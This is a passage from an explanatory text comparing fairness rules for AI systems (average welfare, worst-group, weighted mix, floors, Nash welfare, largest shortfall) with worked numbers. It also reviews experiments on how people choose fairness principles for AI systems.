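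Suppose the city can also choose version R of its phone line, which asks callers to pick from a short list of words. R gives both groups a utility of 0.52. The worst-group objective now selects R instead of Q, which lowers each majority caller's utility by 0.32 and raises each minority caller's by 0.02. The table scores the three versions by six rules, assuming that the city must install one version for everyone. A group's shortfall is how far its utility falls below the most that any available version would give it, so the last rule selects the version with the lowest score.

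| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.520 | P |
| Worst group | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.52 | R |
| Half average, half worst group | 0.540 | 0.636 | 0.520 | Q |
| Average welfare with a floor of 0.45 | Below floor | 0.772 | 0.520 | Q |
| Nash welfare (product) | 0.270 | 0.420 | 0.270 | Q |
| Largest shortfall | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.38 | Q |

All four compromises avoid the bad trade here, but only the weighted mix always limits how much average welfare a developer can give up for a small gain.

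#### A weighted mix

Let λ be the weight on the worst group's utility M, and 1 − λ the weight on average welfare W. If A is the policy with the highest average and X is the policy that scores highest on the mix, then:

(1 − λ)W(X) + λM(X) ≥ (1 − λ)W(A) + λM(A)

Rearranging this gives:

W(A) − W(X) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [M(X) − M(A)]

When λ is one half, average welfare can fall by no more than the worst group's utility rises. The city would therefore not replace C with D, because average welfare would fall by 0.62 and the worst group's utility would rise by only 0.02. On the phone line, the mix selects Q for any λ between about 0.04 and 0.93, so the city doesn't need to choose λ precisely.

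The mix can still give small groups a lot of influence. With λ at one half, if the worst group is 20% of the population, a unit of utility for one of its members counts 6 times as much as a unit for anyone else. If the group is 1% of the population, it counts 101 times as much. The mix also requires utilities with a common zero and a common unit, since the developer has to know which group is worst off and add its utility to an average.

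#### A welfare floor

A floor works well when people can say what level is acceptable, but its exact height can matter a lot. If the city raised the floor from 0.45 to 0.51, only R would meet it, and average welfare would fall by 0.252 to raise the minority's utility by 0.02. A group has the same absolute priority as under maximin until it reaches the floor, after which it has no special priority.

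Applying one utility floor to every group requires measuring their utilities on a scale with the same zero and the same unit. The city could avoid comparing levels of utility by setting the floor in concrete terms, such as the share of street names that the software must transcribe correctly in every dialect. It would still need comparable units to maximise average welfare among the versions that meet the floor.

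#### Nash welfare

Nash welfare, the product of the groups' utilities, limits sacrifices in proportion to what people already have. Moving from Q to R raises the minority's utility by 4% but lowers the majority's by 38%, so the product falls. Multiplying all of one group's utilities by 3 would multiply every product by 3 and leave the choice unchanged, so the groups' utilities don't need to be measured in a common unit.

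It does require a meaningful zero for each group. If the city added 3 to all of the minority's utilities, P would have a higher product than Q, 2.97 to 2.94. Comparing proportions can also favor a very bad trade when a group's utility is close to zero. Suppose one policy gives two groups utilities of 0.90 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.46 and 0.002. The second policy has the higher product, even though the first group loses 0.44 and the other gains only 0.001.

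Maximizing Nash welfare usually reduces total utility less than max-min fairness does. Cao and colleagues prove that, for two players with the same maximum achievable utility and a convex set of achievable utilities, the reduction is at most 6.7% under Nash welfare and 11% under max-min fairness. They also cite a study of heart transplants in the United States in which Nash welfare reduced total utility less.

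#### The largest shortfall

Minimising the largest shortfall requires the groups' outcomes to share a unit but not a zero point. On the phone line, this rule selects Q because the majority falls 0.06 short of its best and the minority only 0.02.

But an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the city could also buy version S, which gives the minority 0.90 and the majority 0.05. The minority's shortfall under Q rises from 0.02 to 0.40, while the largest shortfall under R is still 0.38. The rule therefore switches from Q to R, and the majority loses 0.32 per caller because of a version that the city does not install.

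The rule also ignores how many people are affected. In the collision example, a pedestrian's shortfall is 0.94 if the car brakes, and the passenger's is 0.98 if it swerves. The car therefore brakes, as it would under Leben's rule.

### Choosing weights to meet a floor

A developer can sometimes meet a floor by changing the groups' weights in the average. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proves such a result about whom to ask for preferences. The developer can ask people only a limited number of questions, and an AI model guesses the remaining answers. A person's utility here measures how accurately the resulting training data represent their preferences, not how well the finished system serves them.

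Suppose each person belongs to exactly one group, each group has a minimum average utility, and some allocation of the questions meets every minimum. The paper proves that each group's members can then be given a shared positive weight so that at least one allocation maximising the weighted average utility meets every minimum. That allocation also has the highest unweighted average of all those that meet the minimums. Maximising the unweighted average alone can leave a group far below its minimum even though the budget is large enough to meet it.

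For example, suppose the developer can ask three questions. Two possible questions to group 1 would add 0.10 and 0.08 to the total, and two to group 2 would add 0.05 and 0.04. To maximise the total, the developer asks group 1 both of its questions and group 2 only the one that adds 0.05. If group 2 needs both questions to reach its minimum, the developer can multiply group 2's gains by 2.2, which raises them to 0.11 and 0.088. The developer then asks group 2 both questions and group 1 only the one that adds 0.10.

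The weights also show how strict a floor is. On the phone line, R is the only version that meets a floor of 0.51, and it has the highest weighted average only if the minority's units count at least 64 times as much as the majority's. A city that would reject that weight should lower the floor or look for a better version.

The paper's second result applies when exactly one allocation does best for the worst-off person. An objective that gives strong enough priority to people with low utility will then always select that allocation, overriding any extra weight the developer has given to some groups.

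### What do people choose?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested whether people would choose Rawls's principle. Participants compared principles for distributing income, including maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, and maximising the average while guaranteeing a minimum. They discussed the principles in groups before learning how the choice would affect their own pay. Frohlich and his colleagues found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with maximisation, which neither Rawls nor Harsanyi predicted. Three researchers later repeated the initial experiments in Poland.

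Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the idea to an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies of a game in which four players harvest trees, some from much better positions than others. Each participant's three fellow players were in fact computer programs. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the best positions. Some knew their own position when they chose, and others did not.

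The table shows how much not knowing raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. For example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share of people making that choice from 40% to about 63%.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
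| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral names, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The larger studies suggest that the effect is real but much smaller than in the first study. Google DeepMind (2023), which employed most of the researchers, described the pattern as consistent across all five studies, but the fifth result was not statistically significant. The description "most disadvantaged" may have influenced people's choices in the other studies, but the fifth was also one of the smallest, which could also explain its result.

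Weidinger and colleagues then gave people new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now gain by switching. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now gain by switching, the figures were 29% and 33%, so not knowing their position at first did not make them more likely to keep that choice.

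In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in the choices people made without knowing their position, while whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2%. However, people may mention fairness to justify a choice they made for another reason. Weidinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch in which people gave more priority to the worst-off position when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves. That fits Buchak's view that people should be more cautious on a stranger's behalf.

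These experiments provide less support for maximin than they may seem to. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so participants who wanted a floor or a weighted mix had to pick whichever seemed closer. The assistant also did nothing but add trees to what players could harvest themselves, so when it helped the disadvantaged, better-off players only missed a bonus. Policy D would take away most of what the majority already has.

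People's choices also depend on how researchers present the question. In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2025) found that people who had used a utility-based framework chose different fairness measures for an AI system than people who had not. A developer who asks the public to choose between average welfare and a worst-group objective should therefore also offer the compromises, and show what each group would gain and lose under every rule.
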